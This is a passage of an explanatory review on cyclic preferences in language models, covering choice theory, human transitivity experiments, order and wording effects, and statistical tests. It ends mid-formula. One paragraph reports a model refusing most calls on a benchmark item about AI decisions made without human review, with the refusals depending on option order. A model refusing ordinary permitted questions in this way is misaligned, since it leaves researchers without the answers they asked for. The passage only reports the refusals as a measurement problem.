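# Intransitive preferences in language models: how they are measured and whether to repair them

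## What a preference cycle is and why language models are tested for one

Someone has a preference cycle if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists and psychologists have argued about these cycles in people for more than seventy years. Large language models also make cyclic choices, at least in some experiments.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) give an example from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. They asked GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to choose between two people at a time. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

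One can imagine a reason for each of these answers alone, but they conflict when all three people stand in the road. Whomever the model chooses to hit, there is somebody else it would sacrifice instead. Making two comparisons in a row doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which pair comes first. The car hits the old woman if the model starts by comparing the athlete and the executive, but it hits the athlete if the model starts with the executive and the old woman.

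Testing for cycles is useful partly because it needs no answer key. As Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) point out in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, errors are easy to catch when a task has a correct solution, but many of the judgments people now ask of models have none. Three such judgments can still be inconsistent with one another. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, apply this reasoning to models used as decision aids in criminal justice, hiring and medicine. If no ranking by wrongness fits a model's choices, the model cannot have picked the lesser wrong every time, however good its justifications.

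Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, are more concerned with trust. They think an AI system acting on its own, like a person, is hard to rely on if its choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in a slightly different one. They add that its values must be reasonable as well as consistent. A model that always sacrificed the poorer person, for example, would pass every test for cycles.

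### Preferences, rankings and numbers

The theory of choice starts from a relation between options, "at least as good as" (≽). An agent *prefers* A to B (A ≻ B) when A is at least as good as B but not vice versa. It is *indifferent* between them (A ∼ B) when each is at least as good as the other.

*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often lack complete preferences and get by without them. For example, a diner who likes one dish best doesn't need to rank the rest of the menu.

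*Transitivity* requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, allows for indifference by using the usual formal version, which replaces ≻ (prefers) with ≽ (prefers or is indifferent): if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Here, *coherent* preferences are those that are both complete and transitive.

A *preferential gap* is a failure of completeness in which an agent prefers neither of two options but doesn't consider them equally good either. A gap can be recognized by the fact that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. For example, someone torn between a job as a teacher and a job as a translator may still be torn after the school adds a hundred dollars to the salary. If the person had considered the two jobs exactly equal, the hundred dollars would have decided it.

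A *utility function* u gives each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. A cycle rules it out because if the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and u(A) would have to be larger than itself. A gap, where neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A, also rules it out, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Equal numbers can't represent a gap because a slightly improved A that still has a gap with B would need the same number as the original A, although the agent prefers the improved one.

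Conversely, any complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by scores. Each option gets a list of the options it is at least as good as, including itself, and its score is the length of that list. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity everything on B's list is also on A's, so A scores at least as high. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness B ≻ A. B's list then contains everything on A's list as well as B itself, which is not on A's, so B scores higher. The scores therefore rank the options exactly as the preferences do. Only the order of the scores matters, so 100, 2, 1 would represent the same preferences as 3, 2, 1.

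Whether preferences *ought* to be transitive is a separate and disputed question. Veit recounts an exchange in which the philosopher Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than", which would make little sense as a measure if it formed a cycle. The economist Paul Anand instead compared it with results in team sports, where nobody finds it strange that a low-ranked side with the right line-up can beat the leader.

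### What a model's preference is

Veit also distinguishes several readings of "preference". A mentalist reading treats a preference as a state of mind behind the choice, while a behaviourist reading treats it as the pattern of choice itself. Another option is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one attributes beliefs and desires to a system because doing so predicts what it will do.

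Research on language models mostly needs only the thin, behavioural sense of the word, in which a model's preference is a regularity in its choices and implies nothing about feelings. Chawla and colleagues say that a model behaves *as if* it had an ordering of the options, and they make no claim about the mechanism. Song and colleagues likewise study the structure of the outputs without assuming that models reason as people do. A consistent ranking does not prove that the model weighed anything, since a process with no moral content could also produce one, as Wasson and colleagues note.

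The regularity in a model's choices is probabilistic. Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Wasson and colleagues label the two options "1" and "2" and read off the probability of each label before a token is drawn. Other researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers. Both methods give a *choice probability*, which measures how strongly the model leans to one option over the other.

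One inconsistent triple is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because random variation in a model's answers can also produce one. Suppose a model ranks A over B over C but follows that ranking in only 60 per cent of its answers on each pair. If it is asked about each pair once and its answers are independent, it will produce a cycle 24 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for coin flips. Even a model that follows its ranking 90 per cent of the time will produce a cycle in 9 per cent of such triples.

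### What experiments on people found

People's choices are unsteady too, and later critics argue that the study of human cycles went wrong on this point. The classic experiment is in the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He built five gambles, running from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each step added one twenty-fourth to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to take the bigger prize when comparing neighbours and the better odds when comparing the two ends, which must produce a cycle.

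Amos Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight whose first answers leaned towards a cycle, and had them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. He counted a gamble as preferred when a person chose it more than half the time. He tested whether their choices satisfied *weak stochastic transitivity*: if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they must choose A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it. One chose the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of the comparisons between gambles with adjacent prizes, yet took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time.

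Afterwards, most of the participants said that people's preferences are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices had been intransitive. Tversky doubted that their behaviour was irrational, because comparing options feature by feature saves effort and usually gives a good answer, and he had designed the gambles to make this method fail.

The main statistical challenge came from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*. The paper describes a student who offers his adviser two meeting places at a time. She always picks the nearer one, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes with the day. Overall, she picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two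 times in three. These choices look like a cycle and violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though each one follows a transitive ranking.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether choices could come from *some* mixture of transitive rankings. Such a mixture has a testable consequence. Writing P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B, every triple must satisfy

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

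The adviser just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and the limit is 1. A second adviser picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time. This adviser looks more sensible but fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants departed significantly from a mixture of transitive rankings. When the team repeated his experiment on 18 unscreened students and added two further sets of gambles, again only one person did. Among 107 data sets from earlier studies that pooled answers across people, the team found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. Tversky's statistics were a problem as well as his choice of standard. The team cites a little-noticed 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which kept weak stochastic transitivity as the standard, corrected the statistics, and found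 that only one of his violations was significant.

This is good evidence that genuine human cycles are much rarer than textbooks had supposed, but it doesn't rule them out. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture containing intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Their method assumes that a person draws a preference afresh for every choice. In response, Birnbaum (2011) compared it with a rival approach in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's task in which many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. The adviser violates it too, so that finding and the mixture result can both be right.

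### Five things that are easy to confuse

A cycle in the strict sense lies in the preferences themselves, so it should survive when the experimenter keeps the wording and the order of the options fixed and asks often enough to rule out chance. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman may be one. Chawla and colleagues asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, and the intransitivity they measured remained significant within a single wording and a single order.

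An order effect is a change in a model's choice caused only by which option is listed first. Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two wrongs was morally worse, then asked again with the two swapped. In one set of questions, xAI's model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven kinds of wrong before the swap and as the second least bad after it. An order effect can also make a model appear to have cyclic preferences. A model that always names the first option will choose A when asked "A or B?", B when asked "B or C?" and C when asked "C or A?", which forms a cycle even though the model has no preference among the three.

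In a framing effect, the wording changes the choice while the options stay the same. Song and colleagues gave ten of Meta's Llama models gambles like Tversky's, writing the same chance sometimes as 7/24 and sometimes as 29.17%, and varying how they wrote the amounts of money. They found substantial evidence against a model of transitive choice in only 11 cases, six of them in the one format, out of six, that used percentages and dollar signs. Eleven cases are few, but the gambles themselves were the same in every format.

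Random variation is a change in the answer when the prompt is identical, as with the model that follows its ranking 60 per cent of the time. It can be large even when the underlying preferences contain no cycle. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) reports this in people with damage to a part of the frontal lobe. Their choices shifted from one occasion to the next but still fitted a mixture of transitive rankings.

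A preferential gap is the hardest of the five to see, because most experiments use *forced choice*, a prompt that makes the model name one of two options. An agent torn between the teaching job and the translating job may name teaching over translating, and later translating over teaching with the extra hundred dollars, though it plainly prefers teaching with the money to teaching without. Those answers form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues treat this pattern (A over B, an improved A over A, but B over the improved A) as intransitivity. It may well be, but it may also be a preferential gap hidden by the question format, and forced-choice answers alone aren't always enough to tell which. For this sort of reason, Regenwetter and colleagues advise experimenters to avoid forced choice and let people say that they have no preference between the two.

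The distinctions matter for anyone who wants to fix a model. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the answers can cancel a simple bias towards the first option, and repeating the questions reduces the effect of chance. Neither method removes a real cycle, and a gap may not be a fault.

That leaves the questions of how much inconsistency language models show after accounting for order, wording and chance, and whether removing it does more good than harm. The argument for removing it is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with and less money. But Song and colleagues warn that enforcing transitivity could make a system rigid. With five options, only 12 per cent of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5 per cent fit a mixture of transitive rankings.

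## How option order, labels and wording change a model's choice

To count the cycles in a model's preferences, experimenters first have to get it to make choices. They usually write a question that forces a choice, swap the order of the options, vary the labels and wording, measure how often the model picks each option, and average the results. Each step can remove an error but can also hide information about how the model chooses.

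### Writing the question

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a typical forced-choice prompt. The model had to choose between two options for its annual financial portfolio and reply with A or B only. Option A might offer an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10 per cent, and option B 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the next token should be the answer.

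Forcing a model to choose makes its answers easy to compare, because nobody has to interpret a paragraph of cautious advice, but it can also hide preferential gaps. Buchanan and Foster's "completeness" score can miss these gaps because it measures only how much probability a model puts on the permitted letters. Most of the models they tested scored close to the maximum of 1, but a model with many preferential gaps could score perfectly by always answering A or B. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

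Some models refuse to choose, and refusals can depend on the order of the options too. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure amount of something and a gamble. In one question, where the stake was how many decisions an AI system could make without human review, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 89 per cent of calls when the gamble came first and on 1 per cent when the sure option came first. If an experimenter asked equally often in both orders and threw out the refusals, about nine in ten of the remaining answers would come from the order with the sure option first. The team left Opus 5.5 out of its main analysis.

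### Swapping the order

A model that always picks the first option can seem to have cyclic preferences. Asked to choose a holiday with the questions "Lisbon or Oslo?", "Oslo or Rome?" and "Rome or Lisbon?", it picks Lisbon over Oslo, Oslo over Rome and Rome over Lisbon. It makes each choice 100 per cent of the time, so repeating the same questions will never weaken the apparent cycle.

If the experimenter instead lists each pair alphabetically, the same model picks Lisbon over Oslo, Oslo over Rome, and Lisbon over Rome, which is a consistent ranking. Only two of the eight ways to order the options within the three pairs produce a cycle. A fixed order can therefore make a model with no preferences look incoherent, but it is more likely to make it look coherent.

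Asking about each pair in both orders shows that the model always picks the city listed first. Each city therefore averages 50 per cent against either of the others, so the model appears indifferent between all three.

Real models come close to this. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs. It excluded four smaller models, partly because they consistently picked the first room whatever it offered. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three somewhat older models on pairwise comparisons. The choice depended on the order in 30 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 66 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the three models picked the first answer 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 36.8 per cent expected by chance.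 Prompts written to reduce bias helped a lot on the opinion questions but hardly at all on the pairwise comparisons.

### Changing the labels and the wording

Swapping two options may not show whether a model favours a position or a label. When Buchanan and Foster swapped the portfolios in their prompts, the letter A still came first, so a model that favours the first position would give the same answers as one that favours the letter A. They also tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the letter matters less than the position.

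The problem is worse when the answer is a word, because a model may simply be more likely to produce one word than another. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) built an experiment to separate these influences in Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. Each prompt contained two short documents that recommended different things, such as the project-management methods Agile and Waterfall, and asked which to use. Fitch ran four versions of each prompt.

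| Version | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older, recommends Agile | Newer, recommends Waterfall |
| 2 | Newer, recommends Waterfall | Older, recommends Agile |
| 3 | Older, recommends Waterfall | Newer, recommends Agile |
| 4 | Newer, recommends Agile | Older, recommends Waterfall |

Let e₁ to e₄ be the log odds of the answer "Waterfall" over "Agile" in the four versions. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so zero means an even split. Three sums then pull the influences apart:

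- liking for the word itself: (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4
- effect of the source being newer: (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/4
- effect of coming last rather than first: (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/4

Any preference for the word "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four numbers, so it cancels out of the second and third sums. In a pilot without this balancing, word preferences alone produced a swing of 1.58.

Fitch used 13 word pairs and ten ways of writing the documents. In the condition with the cleanest checks, presenting one document as an official guideline and the other as a fresh team update shifted the log odds by 1.054 in either direction from neutral, while position shifted them by 0.265 in favour of the first document. The gap between the best and worst case is twice as large, so source changes the odds by a factor of about 8 and position by a factor of about 1.7.

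It can be rational to follow the newer of two conflicting documents, and choosing which document to believe isn't the same as preferring an outcome. Fitch also tested only one small model. The effect of being placed first ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 across the ten conditions, although the disagreement between the documents stayed the same. It was strongest when the two documents were worded identically except for the answer. An experimenter therefore can't measure position bias with one template and subtract it from results obtained with another.

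Wording can also change how much a feature seems to matter. Reusens and colleagues estimated the value of each hotel feature from a model's choices. Asking the model to name a price might give a different figure. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied that access to the hotel club was worth HK$1,874 when the prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, but HK$864 when it mentioned only the club. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a club with breakfast is better than a club with nothing specified, so a strict test of framing has to keep the information the same.

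### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

With an open-weight model, the experimenter can read the choice probability directly. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and for two answers A and B

log [P(A)/P(B)] = (u_A − u_B)/τ,

where u_A and u_B are the two logits and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, the gap between the logits is exactly the log odds. One pass through the model is enough, with no sampling error.

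Companies often hide these numbers, so the experimenter has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Buchanan and Foster put each question to the Claude and GPT models 20 to 50 times, depending on the test. With 20 answers, the standard error for a model that is exactly split is 11 percentage points, so a tie can easily look like a 60–40 preference. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers repeatable, but the model then gives its most probable answer every time, so a 51 per cent lean looks the same as a 99 per cent lean.

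Both methods usually capture the answer a model gives before it has reasoned about the question. Buchanan and Foster accept this and call what they measure a default preference, which can differ from the model's preference after reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier OpenAI models came closer to choosing by average payoff when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking first.

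### What averaging cancels and what it can create

Buchanan and Foster correct for position by averaging over both orders, which assumes that the bonus for coming first is the same in each. Let v be the model's preference for X over Y, in log odds, and let b be the bonus. The log odds of choosing the first option are v + b when X comes first and −v + b when Y comes first. Half the difference between the two is v, so the bonus cancels.

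Averaging the two orders cancels the bonus for coming first if that bonus is the same in both. If it is b₁ when X comes first and b₂ when Y does, half the difference is v + (b₁ − b₂)/2. When b₁ and b₂ differ, the measured preference is therefore shifted, and it can be nonzero even when v is zero.

A model might pick X 90 per cent of the time when X comes first, and Y 70 per cent of the time when Y comes first. The log odds of choosing the first option are then 2.20 and 0.85, and half the difference is about 0.7, which corresponds to choosing X 66 per cent of the time. The model may mildly prefer X and have a constant bias towards first place. Or it may have no preference, and first place helps X more than it helps Y, perhaps because X has the longer description. Both explanations predict the same answers, so testing the two orders alone cannot show which is right.

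A stricter rule counts a preference only when the same option wins in both orders. It would record no preference here, which is the safer reading, but it would also discard many real but weak preferences. Neither this rule nor averaging shows what a user will encounter, since a user normally asks once, in one order. It seems best to publish the results for each order alongside the average.

### Transitive choices from models that favour a position

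Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models this way. To measure transitivity, they took three portfolios at a time and corrected each comparison for position. Where the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, they checked whether the third choice agreed, as it would 50 per cent of the time by chance. It agreed 95.7 to 100 per cent of the time in eleven of the models and 85.7 per cent in Claude 4.5 Haiku. Their text gives 95.7 per cent as the lowest score, but their results table has the lower figure for Haiku.

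The same models did badly when both options were the same portfolio. A score of 1 means that the model splits its choices evenly between the two labels, and 0 means that it always picks the same label. Scores ranged from 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.000 for Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning that they chose one label more than 95% of the time.

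These findings are compatible because the transitivity scores are calculated after the correction, and even a modest bias can decide a choice between identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias does no economic harm, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way, and that the bias affects models' choices only when the portfolios are exactly the same.

Buchanan and Foster's own estimates cast some doubt on this. For Gemma 4, a score that rounds to 0.000 implies average log odds of at least 8 in favour of one position, while an extra percentage point of expected return moved the log odds by only about 1.5. A constant bias of that size would outweigh more than five points of return. If the bias instead shrinks when the portfolios differ, as they believe, it isn't the constant bonus their correction assumes.

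The models were also sensitive to a third option that was worse than the other two on both return and risk. Adding it should not change the odds of choosing one original option over the other. No model passed this test fully, and both Claude models scored about 0.5, which corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

The high transitivity scores are good evidence that cycles are rare in this task, but the task makes them easy to avoid. Each portfolio consists of two numbers, and a model that scores every portfolio with the same formula and picks the higher score cannot produce a cycle. A formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from the return accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected log odds.

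In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found that option order can matter even when one answer is plainly better. They gave 30 models 960 investment prompts offering $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. In the key prompts, the investor had a deadline of one to five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

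The team found that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose according to the position of the options, and that the size of the reward and the style of the labels made almost no difference. It chose the money that would come too late 47 to 53 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. Of the 30 models, only frontier ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose money that would arrive by the deadline 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

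Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B mostly kept its preference when the options changed places, although the team says in an appendix that these choices were also sensitive to position. Either way, a model may keep its preference after a swap in one version of a question but change it in another.

### Gains and losses

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated a well-known framing effect in people with a pair of questions published in 1979. In one, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure extra $500 and a 50 per cent chance of an extra $1,000. In the other, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option when the question is about gains and the gamble when it is about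 losses.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put a gain-and-loss question of this kind to twelve models, along with five other questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. They asked each question 100 times. Both wordings appeared in the same prompt, which should have made it easier to notice that they were equivalent, though the models were instructed to treat them as separate.

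They classed an answer as rational if the model took the sure option both times, and as human-like if it switched in the way most people do. They put taking the gamble both times in a third category, "other", although it is just as consistent as taking the sure option both times. Their definition of rationality therefore includes some dislike of risk as well as indifference to wording.

On the preference questions overall, the more advanced models were less rational and more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, the large Claude 3 Opus to four, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five. On the belief questions, which mostly test reasoning about probability and evidence, the more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

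Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches larger models human tastes along with helpfulness, but they didn't test this. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 per cent. Adding a summary of the human biases to avoid cut rational answers by about 29 per cent on the three questions where they tried it.

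### Why newer models look steadier

Mikaelson and colleagues report what looks like the opposite trend. In their basic question, models chose between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The sure amount at which a model switches away from the gamble shows its attitude to risk. A model that maximises *expected value*, the average payoff weighted by probability, should switch at about 10, and a cautious one should switch at a lower amount.

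They gave this choice to 15 OpenAI models from five generations, varying the answer format, the order, whether all the offers appeared together, and whether the model reasoned first. Newer and larger models mostly gave steadier answers. The switching point of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as risk-neutral because the offers were whole numbers and the model switched between 9 and 10.

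They also tested four current models with 37 rewordings of the question and 31 added sentences that should have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely moved. Claude Opus 5 did: swapping the order shifted its switching point by 0.95 tokens, and showing the offers together rather than separately shifted it by 1.46. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but these figures measure spread, so higher means less stable.)

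The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because their trends mostly cover different years. The NBER paper's advanced models include GPT-4, which is where Mikaelson and colleagues' series begins. Where the trends nearly overlap, there is a hint of agreement. In the GPT-4.1 generation, the full-size model switched at 7.57 tokens and the mini version at 10.02, so the larger model was more cautious, as people tend to be.

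The questions differ as well. Bini and colleagues chose questions because people get them wrong, and included losses and unequal probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues used even odds, and the worst outcome in their basic gamble is winning nothing, so their finding that wording hardly affects the newest models may not extend to gains and losses. They expect models to show framing effects like those in people and call for a fuller analysis.

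The two teams also mean different things by a good answer. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair, the gamble and the sure option have the same expected value, so a model that maximises expected value has no reason to prefer either one, and its answer may depend on something irrelevant. In the token game, a model that always switched at 7 would be consistent but would count as cautious.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they calculate, and a calculation gives the same result whatever the order or wording. To test this, they compared older and newer models from seven families and had two other models classify the written explanations. Older models could usually do the arithmetic too, but they more often chose based on the story instead. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that made no use of the story rose from 35 per cent in GPT-4o to 93 per cent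 in GPT-5.6. The team acknowledges that a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose, so these results support their account but don't prove it.

The team later broadened the explanation because some cautious choices were also stable. Rewording barely changed the answers when a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, but it changed them several times as much when the question left it unclear whether to maximise a number or show restraint. Stability seems to depend on whether a model follows a single rule, whatever that rule is.

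Even the steadiest models don't apply the same rule to every gamble. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but gave up about 8 per cent of the expected value for certainty when the average was $10 million. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* that most models kept the same rank in caution across tasks. This ranking can hold even if every model becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

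The steadiness of recent models on gambles is only partly reassuring for research on cycles, because no agreed calculation settles a choice between a harbour view and free cancellation, or between two moral wrongs. Unless a model has been trained to ignore order and wording, experimenters still have to vary both when they ask about such choices. The swap that reversed much of Grok's ranking of wrongs suggests that these changes will affect the answers.

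## How cycles are counted and told apart from random variation

After accounting for order and wording, an experimenter has a choice probability for each pair of options. The simplest way to look for cycles is to count how many sets of three options are cyclic.

### The share of triples that are cyclic

Three options make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns of choice. Six of them fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles that run in opposite directions. If every choice were a coin flip, a quarter of triples would be cyclic on average. Biologists use the same chance level for animals. Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013), in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, let female fish choose between three males, two at a time, and tested whether the choices were transitive more than three-quarters of the time.

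A model with 80 per cent transitive triples therefore scores only slightly better than chance. Random choices are much less likely to be transitive across a whole set of options. Seven options make 35 triples, and random choices produce about nine cycles among them on average. Wasson and colleagues calculate that only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice over seven options, or 0.24 per cent, are consistent with a ranking.

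The cycle rate also depends on how far apart the options are in value. Suppose three options are evenly spaced in value, and a model's log odds of choosing the better of any two equal the gap between them. If the model answers once about each pair, cycles become rarer as the spacing widens.

| Gap between neighbours | Chooses the better neighbour | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
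| 1 | 73% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.4% |

The model follows the same rule in every row, and only the options differ. A low cycle rate may therefore depend more on the options than on the model.

The best-known estimate of how often cycles occur comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which sampled triples at random from preferences over 500 outcomes and found a cycle rate below 1 per cent in the largest models. The outcomes include receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Most triples drawn from such a list will contain at least one easy comparison, which is often enough to make a cycle unlikely. The same models might produce many more cycles if they had to choose between a kayak, a horse and ten terabytes of cloud storage.

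Experimenters can score a triple from one answer per pair, as in the table, or ask about each pair many times and use the majority choice. Using the majority removes much of the noise but hides how strong each preference is.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity, the standard that Tversky used, has a stricter counterpart. As formulas, the two conditions are:

- weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A,C) ≥ 1/2
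- strong stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A,C) ≥ max{P(A,B), P(B,C)}

If a model picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, the weak condition requires it to pick A over C at least 50 per cent of the time, and the strong condition at least 80 per cent. The strong condition is based on the idea that A and C are further apart than either neighbouring pair, so choosing between them should be easier. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also defines a moderate condition, which here would require more than 70 per cent.

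A model that satisfies strong transitivity and answers independently can produce cycles in at most a quarter of its attempts at a triple, the rate coin flips would give. A higher rate is therefore a sign that strong transitivity fails.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, think a threshold of one half is too lenient for language models. Psychologists designed it for people, who guess and get tired, whereas a language model computes the same probabilities every time it gets the same prompt. They add versions of the weak condition with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. But a model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80 per cent of the time, satisfies the condition at 0.9 even though these preferences form a cycle, because none of its choices reaches the threshold. Wasson and colleagues rule this out by also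 requiring the model to decide every pair with a probability of at least 0.9.

Papers also disagree about ties. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C but splits evenly between A and C. Wasson and colleagues count this as consistent with a single ranking, because no majority goes against the ranking ABC. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, counts it as a violation. The model picks C over A at least half the time and A over B at least half the time, so transitivity requires it to pick C over B at least half the time, but it never does. Toyoda's reading follows from the definition above. The disagreement matters in practice because averaging over both orders often produces exact ties.

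A preferential gap can look like a violation for the same reason. The person torn between teaching and translating might flip a coin whenever translating is one of the options, but always choose teaching with an extra hundred dollars over teaching without it. Teaching then beats translating half the time, and translating beats the better-paid teaching job half the time. Weak transitivity would require the worse-paid teaching job to beat the better-paid one at least half the time, but it never does. In a real experiment the coin flips will rarely split evenly, and about one experiment in four will show a majority cycle, a figure that asking each question more often doesn't reduce.

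### Models with one score per option

Many researchers fit a statistical model that turns the choices into scores. The most common is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which each option has one fixed score θ and

P(A,B) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

The gap between two options' scores is the log odds of choosing the higher-scored one. The table of cycle rates above uses this rule. The model assumes that only this gap affects the choice, and that errors on different questions are independent.

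This is a strong assumption, because it requires log odds to add. If A beats B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C three times in four, A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity alone would allow any rate of 75 per cent or more.

In the *Thurstone model*, the values themselves vary. For every question, the chooser draws a value for each option from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then picks the option with the higher value. If the draws are independent,

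P(A,B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The usual version gives all options the same variance, and then it is hard to tell from Bradley–Terry. In the example above it predicts that A will beat C 91 per cent of the time instead of 90.

Cattelan's review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that both standard models satisfy strong transitivity. If A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap always gives a higher choice probability. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges the conditions in a hierarchy in which both standard models imply strong transitivity, strong implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. None of the reverse implications holds.

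Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each option, and this version can break strong transitivity. Let A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8. Then

- P(A,B) = Φ(1/√1) = 0.84
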